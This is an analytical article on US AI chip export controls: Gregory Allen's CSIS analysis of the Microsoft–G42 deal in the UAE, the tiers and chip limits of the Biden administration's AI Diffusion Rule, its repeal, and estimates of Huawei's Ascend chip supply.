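# Gregory Allen and CSIS on the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf chip deals

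## Before the rule: chip licences, the Microsoft–G42 deal and a visit to the UAE

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped it four months later and turned to separate agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both administrations faced demand for very large numbers of these chips from countries that were not close US allies, and a risk that China would get some of the chips or the use of them.

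Gregory C. Allen wrote and testified about that difficulty for several years. He had spent three years as director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and had taken part in government talks with China's military about AI. In April 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS 2022), a think tank in Washington, where he became founding director of the Wadhwani AI Center. He later became a senior adviser there, announced his departure on *The AI Policy Podcast* in April 2026, and now runs his own research firm. According to his biography at SEMICON Taiwan, an industry event, The Economist described two of his reports on chip controls as "very much at the center" of US policymaking, so he was not a detached observer. CSIS takes no policy positions, and the views in its publications belong to the people who sign them.

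### Licences for the Gulf

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Its officials said that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants those models in order to overtake the US military. They repeated this reasoning a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

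Allen's own case rests more on the AI race as a whole. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his later testimony to a Senate subcommittee, he called computing power almost certainly the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI. He cited Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his firm was short of chips, not money. Allen also told the senators that the government had carried out the controls badly in places, a complaint he had made in print several times.

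A ban on selling chips to China works only if chips sold to other countries don't end up there. In August 2023 Nvidia, the American chip designer, disclosed that the US government now required a licence for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, including sales to some countries in the Middle East. Reuters noted that US officials had told Nvidia a year earlier to stop exporting the same two chips to China.

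In October 2023 BIS turned this into a general rule. Exporters now needed a licence (US government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country) for every country in the bureau's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country was also on one of two lists of favoured partners. Group D:5 holds the states under a US arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 holds countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff listed Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman among the other countries affected, along with countries outside the Gulf such as Vietnam. *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, described the added countries as having a heightened risk of diversion to China and gave the UAE as its example.

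BIS promised to start from a presumption of approval for applications to ship to the Gulf states, except where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Applications to ship to China itself met a presumption of denial. But a presumption of approval sets no deadline, and officials can attach conditions to a licence, both of which came to matter a great deal in Abu Dhabi.

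### How chips, or the use of them, reach China

Diversion means passing controlled chips, or what they make possible, to someone the controls are meant to exclude. The crudest form is smuggling, in which a dealer in a third country buys chips legally and resells them. Lin reported in *Nvidia filing shows US extends AI chip ban beyond China and Russia* that A100s and H100s were turning up on Chinese black markets despite the ban, which suggested this kind of resale. In principle, an inspector can catch smuggling by visiting the data centre and counting the chips.

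Counting chips does not prevent remote access, because people normally use AI chips over a network. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi and train a model on them without moving any of them. To prevent that, the data centre's operator has to verify who its customers are and monitor what they run. The American government can also have little legal power over the operator. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE came from conditions in export licences. A buyer that no longer needs a licence is no longer bound by those limits.

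Another risk is theft of the model itself. A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A company serving customers from a data centre abroad will usually install the weights there, where local staff or anyone who breaks into the network might be able to copy them. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

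### Microsoft and G42

In the UAE, all these worries centred on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI firm whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, had supplied much of G42's infrastructure. In November 2023, Fortune (2023), citing The New York Times, reported that Biden officials were pressing G42 to cut such ties and that the CIA had issued a classified report on its chief executive, Peng Xiao.

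Within weeks, G42 announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said in December 2023 (Confino, 2023). In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, still complained to the Commerce Department about G42's "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei, according to SpaceWar. G42 answered that partnerships with Chinese firms were standard practice among global technology companies. On 16 April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. G42's announcement mentioned an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on safety and security, and Microsoft said it had worked out the deal in close consultation with both governments (Associated Press, 2024). Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a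 "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Fortune, 2024).

So the bargain was American chips in return for Huawei's removal. Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley wrote in *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a Washington Institute policy note from November 2024, that the United States had to protect its chips without being so protective that Gulf countries turned to its adversaries. Whether G42 had kept its side of the bargain was a separate question.

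### The October 2024 visit

In October 2024 Allen travelled to the UAE with a delegation of American technology and security scholars. He wrote up the trip with three of them: Georgia Adamson, his colleague at CSIS; Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND; and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published their paper, *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, on 24 January 2025, four days after Donald Trump returned to office.

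Their evidence came from private interviews with senior Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft, conversations with American and allied officials, and a tour of one data centre. CSIS staff arranged some of the meetings through their own contacts. The UAE embassy in Washington helped arrange others and suggested people to meet, though the delegation could refuse its suggestions. The Emirati government paid for some members' travel and accommodation, while RAND paid for its own people. According to the disclosure at the end of the study, the UAE funded none of the research or writing and had no say in the text.

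The embassy's sponsorship is a reason for some caution about the findings, because the embassy clearly thinks such visits are worth the money. It sponsored another think-tank trip in December 2025, and one guest, a supporter of chip controls on China, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) about being "under no illusions" as to the reason for the invitation. But Allen and his co-authors included much that their hosts must have disliked, such as the history of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that spied on journalists and activists. G42 reportedly absorbed a large part of that firm. The sourcing is a more serious weakness than the sponsorship. Nearly everyone who described the inside of the Microsoft deal wanted more export licences, and most of them spoke anonymously, so readers cannot check what they said.

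In those interviews, executives told Allen and colleagues that G42 and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna were building three sites for Microsoft, of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts. Allen and colleagues put the total at the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s, the usual unit for comparing quantities of different chips, but their figures for the individual sites (about 15,000, 15,000 and 50,000 to 60,000) add up to between 80,000 and 90,000. Elon Musk's company xAI was reportedly buying roughly that many for a single supercomputer in late 2024. Microsoft meant to use the sites for inference, which is running finished models for paying customers, and to sell the UAE's government a cloud service that keeps sensitive data inside the country. It also hoped to follow G42 into other markets, beginning with a planned data centre in Kenya.

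The study lists cheap construction, speed and spare electricity as reasons to build in the UAE, but the case for them is uneven. Khazna's 100-megawatt site would reportedly cost $272 million, which the study compares with a global norm almost four times higher. But Khazna's chief executive also gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of new centres, and at that rate 100 megawatts would cost about as much as in the United States. He promised the site in 15 to 18 months. A later model that Just Security cites put the Emirati average at around 22 months before the 2026 war with Iran, only slightly faster than the two years in the United States. The case for electricity looks stronger. The consultancy PwC forecast that the country would have 26.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2030 and use 21.2, and a tenth of that surplus would run more than 500 megawatts of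 data centres.

### Had G42 really left China?

G42's representatives said the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. They said it had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it Huawei's. One of them conceded that a sizable part of the equipment had already lost much of its value, so G42 gave up less than the figure suggests. Microsoft officials told Allen and colleagues that Microsoft staff had watched Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. This is the study's best evidence that G42 really broke with China, though Microsoft had $1.5 billion at stake.

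The sale of the stakes looks much worse once the buyer is known. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by the same national security adviser who chairs G42. The authors judged this to be closer to a reorganisation than a divestment. They also pointed to a Lunate fund full of Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi shares, but that seems weak evidence, since many Western asset managers sell similar funds. They were more puzzled by China's silence. Beijing had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment, but it made no public complaint in this case. The authors suggested, only as a possibility, that this might point to a quiet understanding between the Chinese and UAE governments.

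Other Emirati companies matter more to the security of the chips than the share portfolio does. The state-owned telecoms group e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 on energy efficiency in its networks and data centres. It also works with Microsoft and Amazon, and it owns 40 percent of Khazna, the company building Microsoft's sites. G42 owns the rest. So whatever G42 had done about Huawei, a co-owner of those sites was still doing business with it. Allen and his colleagues could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's work for e& would touch any American-run data centre.

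Emirati officials acknowledged that the UAE had not broken with China altogether. One accepted the word "decoupling" for sensitive technology, in what he called an "isolated part of our economy", but another called complete decoupling "anathema". China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the two air forces exercised together in Xinjiang in July 2024. The authors thought it unrealistic to ask for full separation, given how much the United States itself trades with China. They asked instead whether the UAE could credibly separate its most strategic technology from China, and they found credible separation at G42 but not yet across the country.

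According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17. The allegation suggests that a mistake about G42 could help China's military, but it rests on unnamed sources and concerns conduct before the 2023 break, so it does not show that the break was false.

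### Good locks, by commercial standards

The delegation toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 gave the authors documents listing its precautions: the conditions of its US export licences, closer checks on customers (especially those training frontier models), and more than 100 controls from a catalogue that the US standards agency NIST publishes for information systems. According to press reports the authors cite, the deal also bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

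Allen and colleagues found these claims plausible and in line with normal industry practice, but said they could not fully verify them, since the strength of such controls depends on technical details that visitors do not see. Visitors on a tour can check for fences, guards and racks of the right chips, but not who logs in from another country.

The authors' larger doubt was about commercial data centres in general, which guard against criminals and privacy breaches rather than determined intelligence services. They cited a RAND analysis which found that protecting model weights from such a service takes far better security than AI companies or cloud providers had achieved anywhere, including the United States. G42's claim, in effect, to be as safe as an American data centre was therefore not very reassuring. The authors argued that if officials in Washington thought this security too weak,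 they should say exactly which further controls they wanted and where.

The Emiratis wanted much the same clarity. One G42 executive said the company was losing customers because of compliance, and asked for a single standard that would also bind its competitors. An official resented the UAE's place in group D:4, "grouped with our crazy neighbors", and others complained that no one had told them how to get out of it. BIS kept the UAE in D:4 until July 2026, when it moved the country to a favoured group and let its government and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

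### "Proceed with caution"

Microsoft executives argued that once the UAE ran on American cloud services, the cost of switching would lock it in, and Huawei would struggle to return. If so, approving the chips early would give the United States lasting influence. Allen and colleagues' advice depended partly on this claim, but they did not fully believe it. They noted that the AI company Anthropic already worked across several cloud providers, and that G42 was deliberately buying from several chip makers so that its customers need not care whose chips they used. G42 had enough money and engineering talent that it could probably switch if it wanted to. It stayed for the moment because US export controls had left China unable to make good AI chips in quantity. Emirati officials said repeatedly that they had chosen the American side because of its technical lead.

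G42's executives also spoke of about 5 gigawatts of data centres inside the UAE, some thirty times the capacity of the three Microsoft sites combined. At the authors' rate of 300,000 H100s per 500 megawatts, that would mean around 3 million chips. The executives implied that they would find other partners if Microsoft could not fill the data centres fast enough. The UAE was also developing its own models. Emirati businesspeople, who used American models at work, said the local ones were still poor. With enough chips and talent, however, these might become serious competitors controlled by an undemocratic government with close ties to China.

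Allen, Adamson, Heim and Winter-Levy therefore treated the two plans separately. They argued that the United States could support the Microsoft-led projects, where an American company ran the facility and the clusters were still modest. It should be wary of endorsing G42's wider ambitions and press the Emirati government on what it was doing about China at companies other than G42. They concluded, "For now, however, proceed with caution," but did not specify a number of chips above which the United States should refuse.

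## January 2025: how the three-tier rule worked and why Allen defended it

On 13 January, eleven days before Allen and his co-authors published their study of the UAE, the Biden administration issued the kind of written standard G42's executives had been asking for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and set out who could skip the licence, who would normally get one and who would not. Allen explained the rule the same day with his CSIS colleague Andrew Schwartz in *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), an emergency episode of Allen's podcast.

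Allen's summary was mostly accurate, but he was describing a long regulation within hours of its release, and he left out or blurred several conditions. One of them, a limit on Tier 2 as a whole, would have halved the number of chips a large American company could place outside the closest partner countries.

### Who was in which tier

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Allen said these countries faced "basically no restrictions", which is nearly right. Buyers there needed no licence, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on outside Tier 1 or rent them to outsiders for training the most powerful models. A buyer's parent company also had to be based in Tier 1, so a French subsidiary of G42,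 which is based in Abu Dhabi, would not have qualified for the exception.

Tier 3 consisted of the arms-embargoed states, such as China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. BIS left the rules for them unchanged and continued to presume that it would deny license applications. All remaining countries, from Switzerland to Yemen, were in Tier 2.

BIS put a surprising number of American allies in Tier 2. It said that Tier 1 countries had to have taken measures to stop diversion, and that their companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. It did not explain why any particular country had failed to qualify. Officials told Allen that a Tier 1 country also needed a record of trusted cooperation on sensitive technology and of limiting smuggling. Allen said that Turkey had been a massive source of smuggling to Russia, that Singapore had been a massive source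 of smuggling to China, and that Israel also had a history of smuggling, but he gave no figures for any of them.

Smuggling may well explain why Singapore and Turkey were left out of Tier 1, but it is a less obvious reason to exclude Portugal or Iceland, and 19 of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2. Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow in CSIS's economics programme, suggested in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Washington wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement matched its own, so a loyal ally with a weak licensing office could still fall short. This explanation fits BIS's first test, but it is an inference from the list of countries.

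### Converting the limits into chips

BIS did not count chips. It counted "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores a little over 15,800. Harithas used almost exactly this rate when he turned the country limit of 790 million TPP into 49,901 H100s. Allen's round numbers survive the conversion:

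| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100 equivalents | Allen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, with no licence | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 1,700 |
| One Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 | 50,000 |
| The same country, after assurances to Washington | up to 1.58 billion | up to about 99,800 | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | none given |
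| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 | none given |

Allen did not mention that the 50,000-chip ceiling covered three years. It limited the number of chips in place, so a country that reached it in 2025 would get no more until 2028, except to replace chips that broke or left the country. BIS would presume approval for applications up to the ceiling and apply a policy of denial to those above it.

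He also made the doubling sound more automatic than it was. He said on the podcast that a country could buy another 50,000 chips if it signed a memorandum promising to separate from China in AI technology. Under the regulation, BIS could raise the limit by up to 100 percent once a government had given suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. The passage on these assurances does not mention cutting ties with China. That requirement appears in the conditions for individual companies, which had to show they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms based in arms-embargoed countries.

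For small orders, however, the rule was more generous than Allen described. He spoke of an "express lane" with simpler licensing for purchases under 1,700 chips, but these purchases needed no licence, only a certificate from the buyer and notice to BIS. The allowance renewed every calendar year and did not count toward the country ceiling. Ten separate buyers in one country, each taking the full allowance for three years, could therefore have imported about 51,000 H100s, roughly doubling the number allowed under the ceiling.

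BIS would have struggled to police this. Fang-Wei Lin, a former lawyer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and Harithas pointed out in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that the system relied on buyers to report their own totals. A company that had used up its allowance could order through one that hadn't, and the exporter would generally not see the second transfer.

Harithas also warned that the ceilings would shrink as chips improved. By his conversion, 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200s, or 13,000 GB300s. The amount of computing is the same in each case, but a Tier 2 country would have fallen further behind the frontier, because American clusters would have kept growing while its ceiling stayed fixed through 2027.

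### The company route

Companies that wanted to build very large data centres could apply for validated end user status, which would exempt them from the country ceiling. Chips sent to validated end users did not count against the host country's limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of answers for exporters.

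A universal validated end user (Allen said "verified") had to have its headquarters in Tier 1. One authorisation let it build in any country outside Tier 3, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. Allen gave the example of Kenya, where local buyers could get 50,000 chips, or 100,000 with an agreement, and Microsoft, Google or Amazon could build beyond that limit.

How far a company could go beyond that depended on its size. Allen said that an American company had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States and could place at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. A company with the equivalent of one million H100s would therefore have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could place up to 70,000 in each Tier 2 country. Under these two limits alone, it could apparently place the other 500,000 in Tier 2 by spreading them over eight countries.

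BIS also capped the share of a company's chips outside Tier 1 at 25 percent. A company with a million chips therefore had to keep at least 750,000 in Tier 1, which included the United States, and could place at most 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries. Because of the per-country limit, it would need at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full 250,000. Sam Winter-Levy, who had travelled to the UAE with Allen, listed all three limits in his same-day explanation, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025).

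Allen also spoke as if every universal validated end user had to keep half its computing power in the United States. That requirement applied only to companies headquartered there. A Japanese or French company had to stay within the 25 and 7 percent limits but did not have to keep any chips in the United States.

All of these limits were shares of a company's total, so a company could raise its allowance abroad by building more at home. An American company at its limit would need to add a hundred chips in total, at least fifty of them in the United States, for every seven it added in Abu Dhabi. This was a problem for companies that had planned to grow mainly overseas. Harithas thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7 percent limit.

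A national validated end user could come from any country outside Tier 3, but it needed a separate authorisation for each country where it operated. Allen said that trustworthy firms in places like Israel or Singapore could get certified and buy chips "in the same way" as Microsoft. This was his loosest comparison, because Microsoft's allowance would grow with its fleet, while a national validated end user's would rise on a fixed schedule, from about 40,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set the schedule to keep each company about twelve months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. Such a company also had to give BIS a list of its customers and show how it would prove that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers. One part of the regulation required an agreement between the two governments for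 this status, while another provided only that officials "may" seek assurances first.

These limits would have largely determined how many chips the UAE could get. The three sites G42 was building for Microsoft, at 80,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, exceeded the basic country ceiling but could fit within Microsoft's 7 percent limit if its worldwide fleet was large enough. The roughly 3 million chips G42 wanted for itself were about ten times what a national validated end user could have had by 2027. BIS had thus set the kind of cut-off that Allen and his co-authors had not specified.

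### Locks, customers and model weights

BIS also answered the complaint that Washington never said which security measures it wanted. Validated companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for commercial cloud services. FedRAMP High draws on the same NIST catalogue that G42 was already using. Companies also had to screen staff, guard against insider threats, keep the weights of the most powerful models on dedicated machines, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached the weights. They had until January 2026 to comply with most of these requirements.

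Allen mentioned Chinese espionage but did not mention that BIS had put model weights under export control for the first time. The new licence requirement covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Winter-Levy noted that no existing model had crossed that threshold.

The rule was weaker on remote access. Its text only partly closed the loophole through which Chinese firms rented chips in foreign data centres, although Lin and Harithas wrote that the company authorisations closed it. A validated company could not train a model above the threshold for a customer from outside Tier 1. It could still rent out chips for inference, and BIS said it would prohibit this only if it did the same for data centres in the United States. Validated companies could not serve military and intelligence customers from Tier 3, but they could apparently rent chips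 to an ordinary Chinese company that wanted to run a finished model.

### Why Allen thought it was worth doing

Allen conceded that the measures were "pretty extreme". He called the rule a "break glass in case of emergency" tool, and he saw an emergency because he thought transformative AI was only a few years away. His main evidence was that OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI, a test of novel reasoning, in December 2024. He said the best models had scored about 5 percent a month earlier. He also cited Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected human-level AI during Trump's second term. Another source was an article in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage.

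This can explain why the administration hurried, but not why it wrote the rule. BIS described a year of work across the government, which must have started long before o3. Its stated worries were also more ordinary: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and model theft. Someone who doubted Altman's timetable could still share most of them.

Allen argued that the rule would move Nvidia's sales without reducing them. Nvidia was sold out, and every chip TSMC could make for it had more than one willing buyer, so a chip that did not go to Malaysia would go to Texas or Australia. He added that Nvidia, which hated the rule, had not told its investors that the rule would cost it any revenue.

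The point about supply is strong for 2025 but weakens with each year of a rule that ran to 2027, because the ceilings would reduce Nvidia's sales once production caught up with demand. Nvidia's silence to investors proves little, because the regulation was only a few hours old, even if drafts had been circulating for weeks. Figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Harithas cited, are better evidence. They showed that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in Tier 1, so the limits largely matched where the chips were going anyway.

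Allen also made a diplomatic case for the rule, which he described as applying the logic of the Microsoft–G42 deal to the entire world. The UAE had chosen the American side in AI, and he expected other governments to do the same if Washington publicly offered them the same terms. The rule would also spare them the months of negotiation the UAE had gone through. It rewarded countries for bringing in American cloud companies, which helps to explain why Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was almost alone in sounding relaxed about it. Allen called Smith's position neutral or perhaps "soft support". Schwartz pointed out on air that Smith was a trustee of CSIS.

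Winter-Levy also said that the rule arose because officials liked what they had got from the UAE but found deal-by-deal bargaining too slow to repeat everywhere. He and Allen had attended the same meetings in Abu Dhabi, so this is not really independent confirmation. The model was also less proven than Allen made it sound. On the podcast he said the United States had "successfully persuaded" the UAE, but in the study they both signed eleven days later, he and Winter-Levy were satisfied only about G42. The UAE was also an unusual case, since few countries could afford to scrap so much Chinese hardware. The offer was persuasive only if countries could not simply buy from Huawei instead, and Allen was confident they could not.

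### Electricity, and a guess about Trump

Allen supported the rule but said "this policy will be a disaster" if the government adopted it without "immediate energy permitting reform". Winter-Levy agreed that the rule made sense only alongside such reform.

In the worked example, 500,000 H100s would need more than 800 megawatts at the rate Allen and his co-authors used for the UAE, about as much as a large power station produces. If the company could not get that power in the United States, it could not simply build in the Gulf instead, because its allowance there was a share of a total that had stopped growing. Without new American electricity, the rule would therefore hold back American companies everywhere.

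The Trump administration, which would have to find the electricity, was a week from taking office. Allen stressed that BIS had issued an "interim final rule", which would stand unless Trump's officials acted to stop it. It took effect immediately, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Allen thought the new administration might well keep the rule. He said every Biden control on chips had a precedent in Trump's first term. Marco Rubio, the incoming secretary of state, had regularly complained that Biden's controls were too loose, and Mike Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, was a China hawk. The 50 percent requirement was also plainly a "build in America" policy. Allen did not say the administration was certain to keep the rule, and he noted that Senator Ted Cruz was already trying to turn Republicans against it.

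Other observers had similar expectations. Harithas thought it more likely than not that Trump would embrace the rule and expand it. The law firm Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate the new officials. But Winter-Levy called the rule's survival hard to predict.

They were wrong about the rule, but Allen was right that ignoring it would not remove it. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised to repeal it formally, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Almost a year later, the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*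 (2026) noted, although the government was enforcing it only for certain groups of countries.

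## February to May 2025: the objections, the evidence on Huawei and the end of the rule

The main objection to the Diffusion Rule was that countries denied access to American chips would turn to China instead. Leading AI developers and cloud companies made this argument, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). If they were right, the United States would have lost customers and influence because of the ceilings, and Huawei would have gained a market.

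Allen answered this on the CSIS podcast the day the rule came out. He said Huawei designed good AI chips but could not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan had made most of the AI chips Huawei ever had, on orders from shell companies that hid the real customer, but it had since cut off its Chinese AI customers. That left SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. SMIC could process only about 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at seven nanometres, the grade Huawei needed. Huawei also needed that production line for phones and laptops. Allen said the idea of Huawei exporting AI chips within a few years was "just not credible", and that the alternative to the American offer was "no AI chips".

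Less than eight weeks later he published figures that make this answer look much too strong.

### Huawei's supply, counted again

Allen's report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* came out on 7 March 2025. Government officials had told him that TSMC made more than 2 million dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's front companies, and that Huawei now had all of them. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so this was enough for a million chips. Allen's industry sources said a quarter fail in assembly, which would leave about 750,000. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei, but only after a very large delivery.

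The 910C also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. A US plan to ban sales of this memory to China leaked in August 2024, but the ban did not take effect until December. In March Allen wrote that Huawei had used the delay to stockpile at least a year's supply. On 8 April he went further, telling a House subcommittee that it was a "multi-year stockpile", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*. He complained at the hearing that officials had debated whether to launch a surprise attack or none at all, then compromised on an "attack without the surprise".

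SMIC's capacity was changing too. In January Allen had attributed its limits to a shortage of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, and of tools for etching and depositing material. In March he wrote that SMIC had enough lithography for 85,000 wafers a month across two plants, and that the other tools were the bottleneck. SMIC had just obtained those tools from other Chinese companies, including SiEn and Pensun. These two had bought American equipment legally by promising to make only older kinds of chip and denying any link to Huawei. SMIC negotiated the purchase in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it early in 2025, so it was already removing the bottleneck when Allen recorded his podcast.

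In *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, his written testimony for the April hearing, Allen repeated that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 seven-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. His estimates imply roughly six 910C chips per wafer. Each wafer holds about 80 dies, of which about 16 work fully, enough for eight 910Cs before assembly losses. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance.

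| Wafers a month used for AI chips | Ascend 910Cs a year | H100 equivalents, for inference only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a tenth of the January capacity) | 144,000 | about 86,000 |
| 5,000 (a tenth of the end-2025 target) | 360,000 | about 216,000 |
| 20,000 (all of the January capacity) | 1.44 million | about 860,000 |
| 50,000 (all of the end-2025 target) | 3.6 million | about 2.2 million |

SMIC was unlikely to give all its capacity to AI chips, but on these figures a year's output from even a tenth of its January capacity would provide more inference computing than the 50,000 H100s the rule allowed an ordinary Tier 2 country over three years. For the critics to be right, Huawei only had to supply a few governments that wanted more chips than the rule allowed them.

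There are better reasons than the wafer count to doubt that it would. Chinese companies wanted the chips themselves. In 2024 Nvidia reportedly shipped them a million H20s, a weaker chip designed for China. The Ascends were also poor for training, and their software was immature. The Financial Times had reported that Huawei's own staff found it unstable, and Allen's sources said DeepSeek thought it was years from being a workable alternative. A government that wanted to run a chatbot for its civil servants might accept these problems. A company like G42, which wanted to train its own models and serve American customers, probably would not. So the realistic alternative to the American offer was a limited number of inferior chips, which would go to Chinese buyers first.

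Most of the evidence for these numbers comes from anonymous sources, and the share of SMIC's AI dies that worked is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that it was about 40 percent, twice the share Allen used. His sources rejected this, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources had counted dies with minor faults. If the newspaper was right, every output figure in the table should be doubled.

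These are also estimates and targets from early 2025, and they do not establish how many Ascends Huawei made in 2026 or whether it exported them in quantity. The best later evidence is indirect. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relayed a claim in 2026 that these subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. If that is even roughly right, Chinese companies with easy access to Huawei's chips were still going abroad for American ones, which fits Allen's low opinion of Huawei's chips.

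By March Allen expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. He did not repeat his January claim about exports, but he warned that better software for the Ascends would affect Nvidia's position both inside and outside China. The critics argued that Huawei's growth was a reason to sell more American chips abroad before it caught up. Allen had moved some way towards their premise, but he thought Huawei's growth was a reason to enforce the controls on chipmaking equipment properly, because they kept its output down.

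### Smuggling and the agency that had to stop it

The March report makes a stronger case for the rule's other purpose, stopping diversion. Reporters at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence that it had completed deals worth more than $100 million. Allen found no public evidence of smuggling on this scale before October 2023. Until then Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, so few buyers needed to smuggle.

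The networks had also learned to fool inspectors. When warned of a visit, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines, so an inspector who counted the racks would find everything in place.

Allen noted that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2 percent by shipping address. This gap proves little by itself, since companies often pay through a regional office. Singapore had also recently arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips, and Allen thought the country's place in Tier 2 might have encouraged the crackdown even before anyone had to comply with the rule.

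BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all the exports it controlled, of which chips were a small part. Allen wrote that the worst choice was to regulate aggressively while leaving large loopholes and enforcing weakly. He was describing earlier controls, but the Diffusion Rule ran the same risk because it depended on thousands of buyers honestly reporting their own small purchases. At the April hearing, he said the country bore "all of the costs" of an aggressive policy for a fraction of the benefits, according to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*. His written testimony asked for more money and staff for BIS and did not mention the Diffusion Rule.

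### Had DeepSeek made the chips matter less?

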